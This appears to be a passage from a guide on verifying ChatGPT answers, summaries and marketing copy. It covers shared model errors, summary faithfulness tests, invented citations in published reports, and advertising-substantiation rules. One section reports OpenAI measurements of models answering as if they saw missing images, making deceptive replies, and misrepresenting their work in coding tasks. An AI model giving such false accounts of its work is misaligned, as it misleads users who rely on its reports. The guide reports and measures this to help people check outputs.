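A second model could expose a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time, unless it makes the same mistake. Findings on how often models share errors seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues took questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly made the same error and found that Llama 3.1 70B also made that error consistently on only 9.6% of them. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found far more overlap among more than 350 models.

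| Test | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The percentages measure different things. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. They also used multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers, whereas models making up a birthday can choose from 364 wrong dates.

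To see how the two kinds of percentage are related, suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. Ten of the questions they miss are the same, and they give the same wrong answer to six of those ten.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Only one right | 20 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 |

The models agree on 76 questions, and 70 of those answers are right. The first model's answers are therefore right 92% of the time when the second model agrees, compared with 80% overall. Checking the 24 disagreements would catch 14 of the first model's 20 errors and miss the other six.

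Choosing a second model from a different company helps only modestly. Kim and colleagues estimated that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by about two percentage points on the Helm test and seven on the Hugging Face test, after allowing for accuracy and some other features. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern has continued, today's leading models will make fewer mistakes than those in the study but share a larger proportion of them.

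Almost all models make some of the same errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. When so many models agree, the official answer may be wrong, so the true number of shared errors could be lower.

Shared errors also affect tests that use one model to grade another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the grading model.

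Asking a second model the original question is a better way to check ChatGPT than showing it ChatGPT's answer and asking whether that answer is right, because models can be swayed by suggestions. Tan and colleagues got good results by showing answers to a second model, but they used its internal signals, which users of a chat app cannot access, instead of asking for its opinion. In one test, adding those signals raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

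### Cost, and the effect of reasoning models

Repeating questions takes time and, for anyone who pays by the token, money. The table compares the work required for a single answer in the original experiments and in Şenol's method, which has a model rate the information it needs before it answers.

| Method | Work for one answer |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 40 replies |
| SelfCheckGPT | 21 replies, plus about 160 yes-or-no checks for a passage of eight sentences |
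| Semantic entropy | 11 replies, plus roughly 20 to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another |
| Şenol's self-questioning | 3 calls to the model |

Terven and colleagues' selector takes less computation to run than the first three because it needs only one answer, but it has to be trained first.

Recent research suggests that voting helps less than it did in 2022. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with modern models, adding replies soon stops improving accuracy and sometimes lowers it, while the cost keeps rising. Many problems that once needed a vote are now easy enough to solve in one attempt. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting over three replies roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on a test of common sense and by 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Three replies may be too few, since according to the paper, reliable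 gains often take 10 to 40.

Voting only on selected questions could save much of the computing. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on maths problems and calculated what would happen if an ideal rule could pick the right questions to vote on in advance. In all 12 comparisons, this did at least as well as voting on every question, with 23–30% of the computing. No real rule can pick perfectly, so this is an upper limit on what users could gain.

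Reasoning also makes agreement less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with reasoning switched on and off. On questions that weren't multiple choice, reasoning reduced the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. Wrong answers became more alike, so asking the same question repeatedly was less likely to expose them. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which the models showed more confidence, but this did no better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, test and model.

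This matters for ChatGPT because many of its models now reason before they answer. Althoubi's finding fits GPT-6.2 Astra's results on *Humanity's First Exam*, where most errors were in a few tasks and repeating a task exposed few of them. Five matching answers from a reasoning model are therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than five from a model that reaches its answers in more varied ways.

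### What to do with the answers

Disagreement is a good reason to check an answer. If replies in separate chats give different dates, the most common date is only the best guess. If the replies differ only in how detailed they are, the user should check the extra details first, because fewer replies support them.

Answers that agree can still be wrong. Agreement can justify leaving a minor detail unchecked, especially if a second model gives the same answer, but a drug dose, a legal deadline or a figure for publication still needs checking. High stated confidence adds little, since a model can express as much confidence in an error it repeats every time as in a fact.

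Only a source outside the models can confirm whether an answer is correct. Manakul and colleagues compared the two approaches by replacing the 20 extra samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The correlation with human grades rose from 0.78 to 0.86, although one paragraph could not cover everything in the passage. A page that ChatGPT links to can serve as the outside source, but a page cited by two models is still only one source. For the library's opening date, a 1923 local newspaper report would be better evidence than any number of matching replies.

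## Summarising reports with ChatGPT

ChatGPT can misrepresent a report when summarising it. The user already has the original to check the summary against, but the only sure way to find errors is to read the report, which is the work the user hoped to avoid.

### How a summary goes wrong

Suppose a county's report on its libraries contains this sentence: "In a six-month trial of Sunday opening at 6 of our 14 libraries, visits were 8% higher than a year earlier, although two of the six lost weekday visitors." The table shows seven ways a summary could fail.

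| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Added fact | "Staff welcomed the change", when the report does not mention staff opinion |
| Contradicted fact | "All six libraries gained weekday visitors" |
| Altered figure | "Visits were 18% higher" |
| Lost qualification | "Visits to the county's libraries were 8% higher" |
| Finding made too general | "Sunday opening increases library visits" |
| Omission | Nothing about the two libraries that lost weekday visitors |
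| Unread file | A plausible summary based only on the report's title |

A reader who finds the original sentence will easily catch the first three. The next three are harder to notice because the summary still resembles the report. "Sunday opening increases library visits" applies a result from six libraries over six months to all libraries over any period. It also implies that Sunday opening caused the increase, although visits may have risen for another reason.

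A fact that ChatGPT adds to its summary of a county report, such as the county's population, may be true and useful to readers who want background. But anyone who quotes the summary as the county's own account will attribute to the county something it never published.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes a summary of his 2018 paper that Anthropic's Claude wrote for him in April. The paper analysed poems about environmental change from workshops in Manchester and Bristol. Claude wrote that it proved poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study was not about memory and the paper does not contain that figure. Claude also gave the wrong publication year, 2019.

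Illingworth noticed only because he had written the paper. An exact figure like 27% makes a sentence look checked. He doesn't say whether he uploaded the paper or only named it, so Claude may have written the summary without the text. He finds that newer models do much better, but he now sees summaries that overclaim. They describe a real source but turn a correlation into a cause, or present one of the study's stated limitations as a main finding.

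### Files that ChatGPT never read

ChatGPT may not receive all of a report's text even when the upload seems to work. A scanned PDF may contain only images of pages, with no text for the software to extract, and a very long report may reach the model only in part. ChatGPT can often still write a believable summary from just the title and the user's request.

To test what its models do when material is missing, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted how often a model answered as if it could see them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 when it reasoned first. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same results, rounded to 0.87 and 0.09. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools or missing content and rewarded it for admitting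 that it could not complete them.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, gives results for the next two models.

| Model | Answered despite the missing image | Published |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7% | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% with a strict answer format, 34.1% with a lenient one | December 2025 |
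| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% with a strict answer format, 54% with a lenient one | December 2025 |

The rise from 9% to 34% may partly reflect a change in how OpenAI measured deception. In August it reported the share of replies classified as deceptive, while in December it described the measure as whether the model attempted an answer. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable because both results come from the same document.

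OpenAI traced part of GPT-5.2's result to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys such a rule cannot report that the image is missing. Even with lenient rules, though, GPT-5.2 was still 20 points worse than GPT-5.1. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, OpenAI's monitoring flagged fewer of GPT-5.2's replies as deceptive (1.6%, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1). Deceptive replies include those with invented facts or false reports of using tools.

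OpenAI has since replaced all four models in ChatGPT. Its tests of newer models for false reporting are encouraging but don't involve missing documents. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at reporting that a search tool was unavailable. In programming tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning effort.

GPT-5.2's result is still useful for writing prompts. Asking for "exactly five bullet points and nothing else" makes the model less likely to mention a missing file, so it is better to add an instruction such as "If any page is missing or unreadable, list it before the summary."

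### How people and software score faithfulness

People score a summary by splitting it into claims and checking each one against the source. A claim can be *supported*, *contradicted* (the source gives a different fact) or *added* (the source neither states nor implies it). Graders need a rule for additions that are common knowledge. Without one, if a report mentions Paris and the summary adds "the French capital", some graders will count an error and others won't.

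Software is faster. Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from business documents, has published a table of hallucination rates since 2023. Its scoring program, HHEM, compares a summary with the source and produces a number from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is

*hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ summaries the model wrote*

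A rate of 10% therefore means that one summary in ten failed, not that one claim in ten was false. The calculation excludes any document the model declined to summarise, so declining the hardest ones could lower a model's rate. Vectara publishes the share of documents each model summarised so that readers can check for this.

A second language model can also grade a summary. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, a method that first shows the grading model examples of hallucinations people have marked in other summaries. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents supplied to the model.) Vectara's researchers developed the method because existing detectors had weaknesses, and they report that the examples substantially improve automatic scoring.

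Automatic and human graders can still disagree often. In 2025, OpenAI had people recheck claims that its grading model had marked, and they agreed with the model on 75% of them. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the model tended to catch more of the real errors than the people did. That test measured factual accuracy, and the model could search the web, but people judging a summary can also miss errors.

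None of these scores counts omissions, so a summary that only copied one sentence from the report would pass every faithfulness test even though it would be almost useless.

### Vectara's two tests

Vectara's results depend heavily on which documents it uses. The older test had about 1,000 documents, and by 2025 the leading models had become hard to tell apart on it. In late 2025 Vectara introduced a harder test with more than 7,700 articles on law, medicine, finance, technology and other subjects, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex, such as a technical manual on how a chip's pin settings determine how a device starts up.

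| Test | Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Older, April 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | 0.8% |
| Older, April 2025 | GPT-4.5 Preview | 1.2% |
| Newer, late 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Newer, late 2025 | GPT-5 | above 10% |
| Newer, late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
| Newer, March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Newer, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Newer, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

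The 2025 figures come from Vectara. The March figures come from Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) and the May figure comes from CodingFleet (2026), both of which copied them from Vectara's table. The figures do not include the GPT-6 models.

GPT-5's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the test. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported a lower rate for GPT-5 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 2.6%, apparently on the older test. On the newer test, GPT-5's rate was above 10%, at least four times as high as before. Vectara found that rates rose with article length and were higher for complex text.

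Small differences in the table could be due to chance. With 7,700 articles, a rate of 10.4% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way, so Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are effectively tied. On the older test, o3-mini's rate of 0.8% represents about eight faulty summaries, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 1.6%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Vectara noted that several reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10% but did not explain why. Vectara tells models to use only the passage, draw no inferences and keep the summary to a fifth of the original's length. A model that reasons at length may be more likely to fill gaps or draw conclusions, which would count as errors in this test even when the conclusions are sensible. Such a model could still be a reasonable choice for interpreting a report, but not for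 summarising only what it contains.

### Findings made broader than the source

Some of the most misleading summaries contain no invented fact at all. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three kinds of change:

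- from a result about particular people to a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- from the past tense, which describes one study, to the present tense, which suggests that the result holds generally
- from a finding to a recommendation

In one example, the original study reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and the conclusion quoted from the study had not called the drug safe.

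The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts each newer model made broader, first when Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for a summary and then when they also told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model, tested in March 2025 | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | – |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |
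| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | – |

Twenty of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the other 80 conclusions, or 60%, and narrowed a broad conclusion only three times.

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every newer model tested with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They also suggest that training on human ratings favours confident, widely applicable statements. The tendency was stable when they repeated the test, so comparing a second ChatGPT summary with the first would probably not have revealed it.

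For models available through an API, setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. ChatGPT's users can't change the temperature in the app.

Experts also exaggerate findings, but in this test they did so less than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the 100 full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, but the difference in the number of broad conclusions is smaller than that suggests. If 30 of 100 expert summaries had one, for example, those odds would mean about 68 of 100 for the models, a little over twice as many. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a press officer might have done no better than ChatGPT.

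Peters and Chin-Yee define overgeneralisation strictly, so even a change of tense can count. One original reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. This change would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether other evidence justified the broader statements. Their count therefore overstates the number of harmful changes, but it includes many like the dulaglutide example, which could affect how a doctor treats a patient.

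Vectara's detector probably misses most changes of this kind. In spring 2025, GPT-4.5 failed on 1.2% of documents in Vectara's older test, while Peters and Chin-Yee found that it broadened 26 of 100 medical abstracts. The two tests used different documents, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A low hallucination rate shows that a model seldom invents things, but it is weak evidence that the model keeps the limits on a study's conclusions.

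Illingworth cites a 2026 study of six models and 100 peer-reviewed articles that measured how often summaries turned a correlation into a cause, and found that adding guardrails to the prompt can reduce the problem. This need not conflict with the earlier result, since telling a model not to present associations as causes is much more specific than telling it to be accurate. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, point out that scientists often write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which different audiences can interpret differently. If a report contains such a sentence, a summary can repeat it faithfully and still leave readers thinking the evidence applies more broadly than it does.

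### Answers about the news

Two studies led by broadcasters tested how well AI assistants report journalism. In *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, published in February 2025, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and had its journalists rate the answers. The journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong dates or figures. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article.

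ChatGPT misrepresented its sources less often than three other chatbots. Peters and Chin-Yee cite rates of 15% for ChatGPT, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Copilot and 34% for Gemini.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, then worked with the BBC on a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the same four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, so ChatGPT's rate must have been below 38%.

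These rates do not apply directly to summaries of an uploaded report. The assistants had to find their sources as well as represent them, whereas a user who uploads a report supplies the source. The journalists also counted problems such as missing context and opinion presented as fact, which a test like Vectara's would not count. Both studies also tested models that OpenAI has since replaced. The altered quotations are still a useful warning, because ChatGPT can make the same error when it summarises an uploaded report.

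### Checking a summary of a report

The following procedure takes most of its checks from the failures above. It works best in a new chat with only one report attached.

1. **List the key points first.** Before reading ChatGPT's summary, the user skims the report's introduction, conclusions and section on limitations, and writes down about ten points that a good summary must contain. Someone who reads the summary first will tend to notice only what it includes. If the subject is unfamiliar, questions can replace points: how many people took part, what it cost, what the researchers could not establish.

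2. **Confirm that ChatGPT has the whole file.** The user asks for the first sentence on three pages, including one near the end and one after a long table, and compares them with the report. Asking "Did you read all of it?" is no use, because the model can say yes either way. A further test is to ask for a summary of an appendix that does not exist.

3. **Ask for page references and exact sentences.** Illingworth's prompt asks for the sentence that supports each statement, and for a note when the source found only a correlation or when the point comes from its limitations. The user then searches the report for the quoted words. ChatGPT can invent a quotation, and a page number may refer to the PDF's numbering instead of the printed one, so a reference is only a place to look.

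4. **Check every figure and its qualification.** For each number, the user compares four things with the report: the value, the unit, what it measures and whom it covers. "8% higher" and "8 percentage points higher" are different claims. Words such as "may", "in this sample" and "compared with placebo" deserve the same attention as the numbers.

5. **Compare the summary with the list.** Each missing point is an omission. The user can ask ChatGPT to add it, but then has to check the new sentence too.

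Users can prevent some of these errors by giving ChatGPT specific instructions instead of asking for accuracy in general. They can ask it to report results in the past tense, keep the sample size and dates beside each finding, and leave out recommendations that are not in the report. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers build the past-tense rule into their systems, but did not test this.

Error rates rise with length, so it may also help to summarise a long report chapter by chapter. But a warning in one chapter may apply to a result in another. For example, the methods chapter might include a note that the visitor counters were broken for a month, which a summary of the results chapter alone would leave out.

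### An audit of one summary

Suppose ChatGPT summarises the county's 40-page libraries report in 25 claims. The user finds 22 of them in the report. One claim contradicts the report ("All six libraries gained weekday visitors"), and two, about staff opinion and a neighbouring county, do not appear in it. The summary covers seven of the ten key points on the user's list.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
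|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 22 ÷ 25 | 88% |
| Contradicted claims | 1 ÷ 25 | 4% |
| Added claims | 2 ÷ 25 | 8% |
| Coverage of key points | 7 ÷ 10 | 70% |

Support and coverage are best reported separately. Averaging them to 79% would hide the difference between a short, entirely faithful summary that omits half the report and a long one that covers everything but contains several errors.

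The percentages also give every claim equal weight. The added remark about a neighbouring county may do no harm. But suppose the three missing points are the loss of weekday visitors at two libraries, the cost of Sunday staff and the broken counters. These omissions and the contradicted claim would all make Sunday opening look better than it was. A councillor who read only this summary could vote for the wrong policy, even though 88% of its claims were supported.

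The result also depends on how strictly the user defines support. If four of the 22 supported claims have lost an important qualification, such as the restriction to six libraries, counting them as failures lowers the supported share from 88% to 72%. Recording overly broad claims in a separate category keeps the user from missing the kind of error that Peters and Chin-Yee found most often in summaries.

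The audit is complete for this summary because the user has checked every claim. However, 25 claims from a single summary are too few to reliably estimate the error rate in other summaries. A user with many similar reports to process can get a better estimate by auditing several whole summaries chosen at random.

### Which reports to summarise

An audit like this can take as long as reading a ten-page report, so ChatGPT saves the most time when the user needs only a rough idea of the contents, such as when choosing which five of fifty reports to read. Picking a report because of a wrong summary does little harm, since the user will notice the mistake on opening it. Wrongly rejecting a report is a bigger problem, but the user can estimate how often this happens by reading a few of the rejected ones.

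Summaries also suit reports with plain text, a clear structure and a single subject, especially if the reader already knows the field. Minutes of a routine meeting are a good example, since attendees can correct the summary. Reports made up mostly of charts, scanned pages or complicated tables are less suitable, and the user should check their numbers against the original pages, because reading images is still a common source of errors, even for GPT-6.2 Astra.

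A person should read the whole report when the decision depends on exceptions and limits. In a contract, one clause can cancel a clause that appears twenty pages earlier. In a drug trial, the dose, the comparison group and the side effects matter as much as the main result. Safety investigations, audited accounts and legal judgments also need a full reading, as does any report that the reader will publicly criticise or quote. ChatGPT can still help by finding the passages on a given subject or explaining a technical term, provided the reader then reads the original passage.

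Some reports also cite sources that do not exist, and a faithful summary will repeat claims based on them. If a decision depends on such a claim, the reader has to check the source the report cites as well as the summary.

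## Writing marketing copy and other text for publication

Unlike a summary, marketing copy often has no source document to check it against. If a shop owner types "Write 80 words about our steel flask for hikers", ChatGPT has only the product and its intended buyers to work from. Any specific claim in the reply, such as how long the flask keeps coffee hot, is then a guess based on other flasks.

Asking for persuasive text makes such guesses more likely. "Keeps coffee hot for 12 hours" is more convincing than "keeps coffee hot". The advertisements in a model's training text are full of figures like that, so the model is likely to write one even when the user has supplied none.

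Copywriters also want variety, since 50 product descriptions that all begin the same way are dull to read. But ChatGPT produces both the wording and the facts by the same random choice of tokens, and it has no setting that varies the wording while keeping the facts fixed. One draft may call a flask "light" and the next "easy to carry", which is the kind of variation a shop wants. If the request doesn't say how long the flask keeps drinks hot or cold, the figure can just as easily change from 12 hours in one draft to 8 in the next.

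### Content that needs proof

The invented examples below show what could go wrong in copy for the flask.

| Content | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Product features | "Dishwasher-safe", when only the lid is | The manufacturer's specification |
| Prices | "Now £24", a week after the offer ended | The current price list, including taxes and delivery |
| Comparisons | "Lighter than any other flask" | Measurements of the competing products |
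| Health claims | "Prevents headaches on long walks" | Scientific tests |
| Environmental claims | "The sustainable choice" | Evidence on the product's whole life cycle |
| Statistics | "Nine in ten hikers prefer it" | The survey itself |
| Testimonials | Praise from a customer in Leeds who never wrote in | The customer's message and permission |
| Quotations and named experts | A comment from a mountain guide who does not exist | The speaker |

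### False claims that reached publication

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies around the world use *agentic AI*, meaning AI that carries out tasks in several steps. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations. Only five accurately cited real sources. Of the rest, 28 resembled a real source but had a reworded title or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

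Of the 33 sources that GPTZero could identify, 12 supported the report's claim, seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it. For its claim that a Japanese railway used AI agents to predict disruptions, the report cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. It also cited a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN in which the "agents" were human staff.

UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's AI report described their use of AI incorrectly, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. KPMG removed the report from its websites and began an investigation. It has announced no financial loss, but the report's claims had already spread to trade publications, a Czech newspaper and answers from ChatGPT and Gemini.

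Nobody has established which tool KPMG's staff used. GPTZero inferred that AI was used because nearly every title was reworded, which a person would be unlikely to do. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. GPTZero sells the citation checker it used, so it gains from finding errors, but the four organisations' objections do not depend on that software.

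Deloitte's case is better documented, because Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released its letters. The department had commissioned Deloitte to review the system behind its compliance rules for people on welfare. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. In August a welfare academic told a journalist about errors in it, and the journalist contacted the department. The report cited two books under the name of the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither exists.

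Deloitte had permission to use AI to analyse computer code. It told Australia's finance department that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. It did not name the tool. Completing a citation means supplying facts, which makes it riskier than formatting one, a job many people would consider safe for ChatGPT.

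The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had repaid over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It corrected the report but stood by the findings.

Government bodies have published similar errors under their own names. The news site Rest of World collected these cases, among others.

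| Document | Faults | Evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | The minister called it "the most plausible explanation" |
| US *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health, May 2025 | Nonexistent studies, and wrong conclusions from real ones | Some web addresses contained "oaicite", often a sign of ChatGPT |
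| Deloitte's health staffing report for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | Invented citations | Rest of World attributes them to Deloitte's use of generative AI |
| Threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong | The agency admitted it |

Only the American report contains a clue pointing to ChatGPT in particular. The White House called that report's errors "formatting issues" and uploaded a corrected version within hours. *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (Peyton, 2026) reported that South Africa withdrew its policy altogether. The minister promised consequences for those who had drafted it. In Canada, The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* put the cost of the report at $1.6 million. Deloitte again stood by its recommendations, and the province now requires bidders for its contracts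 to disclose how they plan to use AI.

Invented people are also a problem for anyone who writes articles or press releases. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found that the site News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another story quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director. EFF did not establish whether the site used AI.

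In an earlier, clearer case, the technology site WinBuzzer attributed invented quotations to two real EFF staff members in 2025, with links that led nowhere. When EFF complained, the site's editor-in-chief, Markus Kasanmascheff, replied that he used AI tools, which he did not name, for research and citations and had "relied too much on it". He wrote that he had been checking citations, but not thoroughly enough.

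### Who answers for a false advertising claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for their claims, meaning objective evidence, before an ad runs. The kind of evidence depends on the claim. An ad stating that two out of three doctors recommend a painkiller needs a reliable survey showing exactly that. Health and safety claims usually need scientific evidence that qualified people have evaluated. Letters from satisfied customers and money-back guarantees are not enough.

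The FTC judges an ad by what a reasonable consumer would take from it, so advertisers need proof of the claims an ad implies as well as those it states. For example, an ad that says a mouthwash "kills the germs that cause colds" implies that the mouthwash prevents colds. Because the test is how consumers understand the ad, it should make no difference whether a person or ChatGPT wrote it.

Sellers are responsible for claims about their products. Under the FTC's *Advertising and Marketing on the Internet*, agencies, website designers and catalogue companies can also be liable if they help prepare a deceptive ad or know about the deception. An agency has to review the evidence itself rather than accept a client's assurance. A freelancer who uses ChatGPT to write for a client should therefore ask to see the client's evidence. The FTC can order a company to stop running an ad, and in 2025 the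 fine for breaking such an order was up to $53,088 per ad per day. Courts have also made advertisers refund customers.

The UK has a similar rule. The Advertising Standards Authority enforces the CAP Code, which covers advertising outside television and radio. Before publication, marketers must hold documentary evidence for any claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective. For a testimonial, they must hold contact details for the person who gave it and evidence that it is genuine. Obvious exaggeration is allowed if it does not mislead. Marketers have primary responsibility, but agencies and publishers must also follow the Code.

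Advertisers remain responsible for their ads when they use AI. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* describes a ruling against the underwear company Stripe & Stare, which the ASA held primarily responsible for an ad that came from Google's automated tools. That ruling concerned a sexualised image rather than a false statement, but the ASA applies the same principle to claims, which marketers must be able to substantiate however they produce them.

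The Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 for businesses that let AI agents deal with customers. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. Fines under UK consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

A statement can be accurate in every detail and still break these rules, so a reviewer who checks only names and numbers can miss the problem. In the FTC's example, a company labels a rubbish bag "recyclable". The material may qualify, but hardly anyone separates rubbish bags from other rubbish at a landfill site, so the claimed benefit does not exist. The clothing company Superdry had a similar problem with the word "sustainable". According to Mondaq, the ASA accepted that Superdry's evidence about its materials was relevant, but found that it did not prove the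 unqualified claim.

### Working from a fact sheet

With a fact sheet, a reviewer can check marketing copy by comparing two texts, rather than searching for errors without a source document. Advertisers need evidence for their claims anyway, so most of the work of preparing the sheet would be necessary even without ChatGPT.

1. Someone who knows the product writes the sheet and has it approved. Each line gives one fact, the evidence for it, any condition attached and the date of the last check. For the flask, "hot for 8 hours" needs the test result beside it, including the starting temperature and what counted as hot. It also helps to list claims that the company cannot support.

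2. The writer pastes the sheet into a new chat and tells ChatGPT to use nothing else. The prompt can rule out added figures, comparisons, awards and customer comments, and ask for the words "FACT NEEDED" wherever a sentence requires something that is not on the sheet. This gives the model an alternative to guessing. It is no guarantee, since models given a similar instruction in Vectara's tests still hallucinated.

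3. The writer lists every claim in the draft, including those that an adjective or a picture implies. ChatGPT can produce a first list, but a person has to compare it with the draft, because nobody will check a claim that is missing from the list.

4. A person compares each claim with the sheet. A claim that goes beyond the sheet has to be cut or reworded, even if it is probably true.

5. A named person approves the final version and keeps it with the sheet. Any later change to the text, including a request to ChatGPT to "polish" it, means checking the altered sentences again.

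Suppose that, according to the sheet, the flask holds 500 ml, weighs 310 g, keeps drinks above 60°C for 8 hours and has a dishwasher-safe lid. A check of one draft might look like this.

| Draft | Fact sheet | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Holds 500 ml" | 500 ml | Keep |
| "Keeps coffee hot all day" | Above 60°C for 8 hours | Change to "for 8 hours" |
| "Dishwasher-safe" | Lid only | Change to "dishwasher-safe lid" |
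| "Light as a feather" | 310 g | Keep as obvious exaggeration |
| "A favourite with mountain guides" | Nothing | Cut |
| "Kinder to the planet" | Nothing | Cut |

Two of the faulty claims overstate a true fact, much as summaries broaden a study's findings. A reviewer who checks only whether the sheet mentions dishwashers would miss the error in the third row. The sheet can also be wrong or out of date, and then every description based on it will repeat the mistake.

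### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose a shop asks for 50 descriptions with 12 claims each, or 600 claims. If 2% are false, the drafts contain 12 false claims. A reviewer who catches 80% of them will find nine or ten and leave two or three. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one false claim reaches customers is

*1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.2)^600 = 91%*

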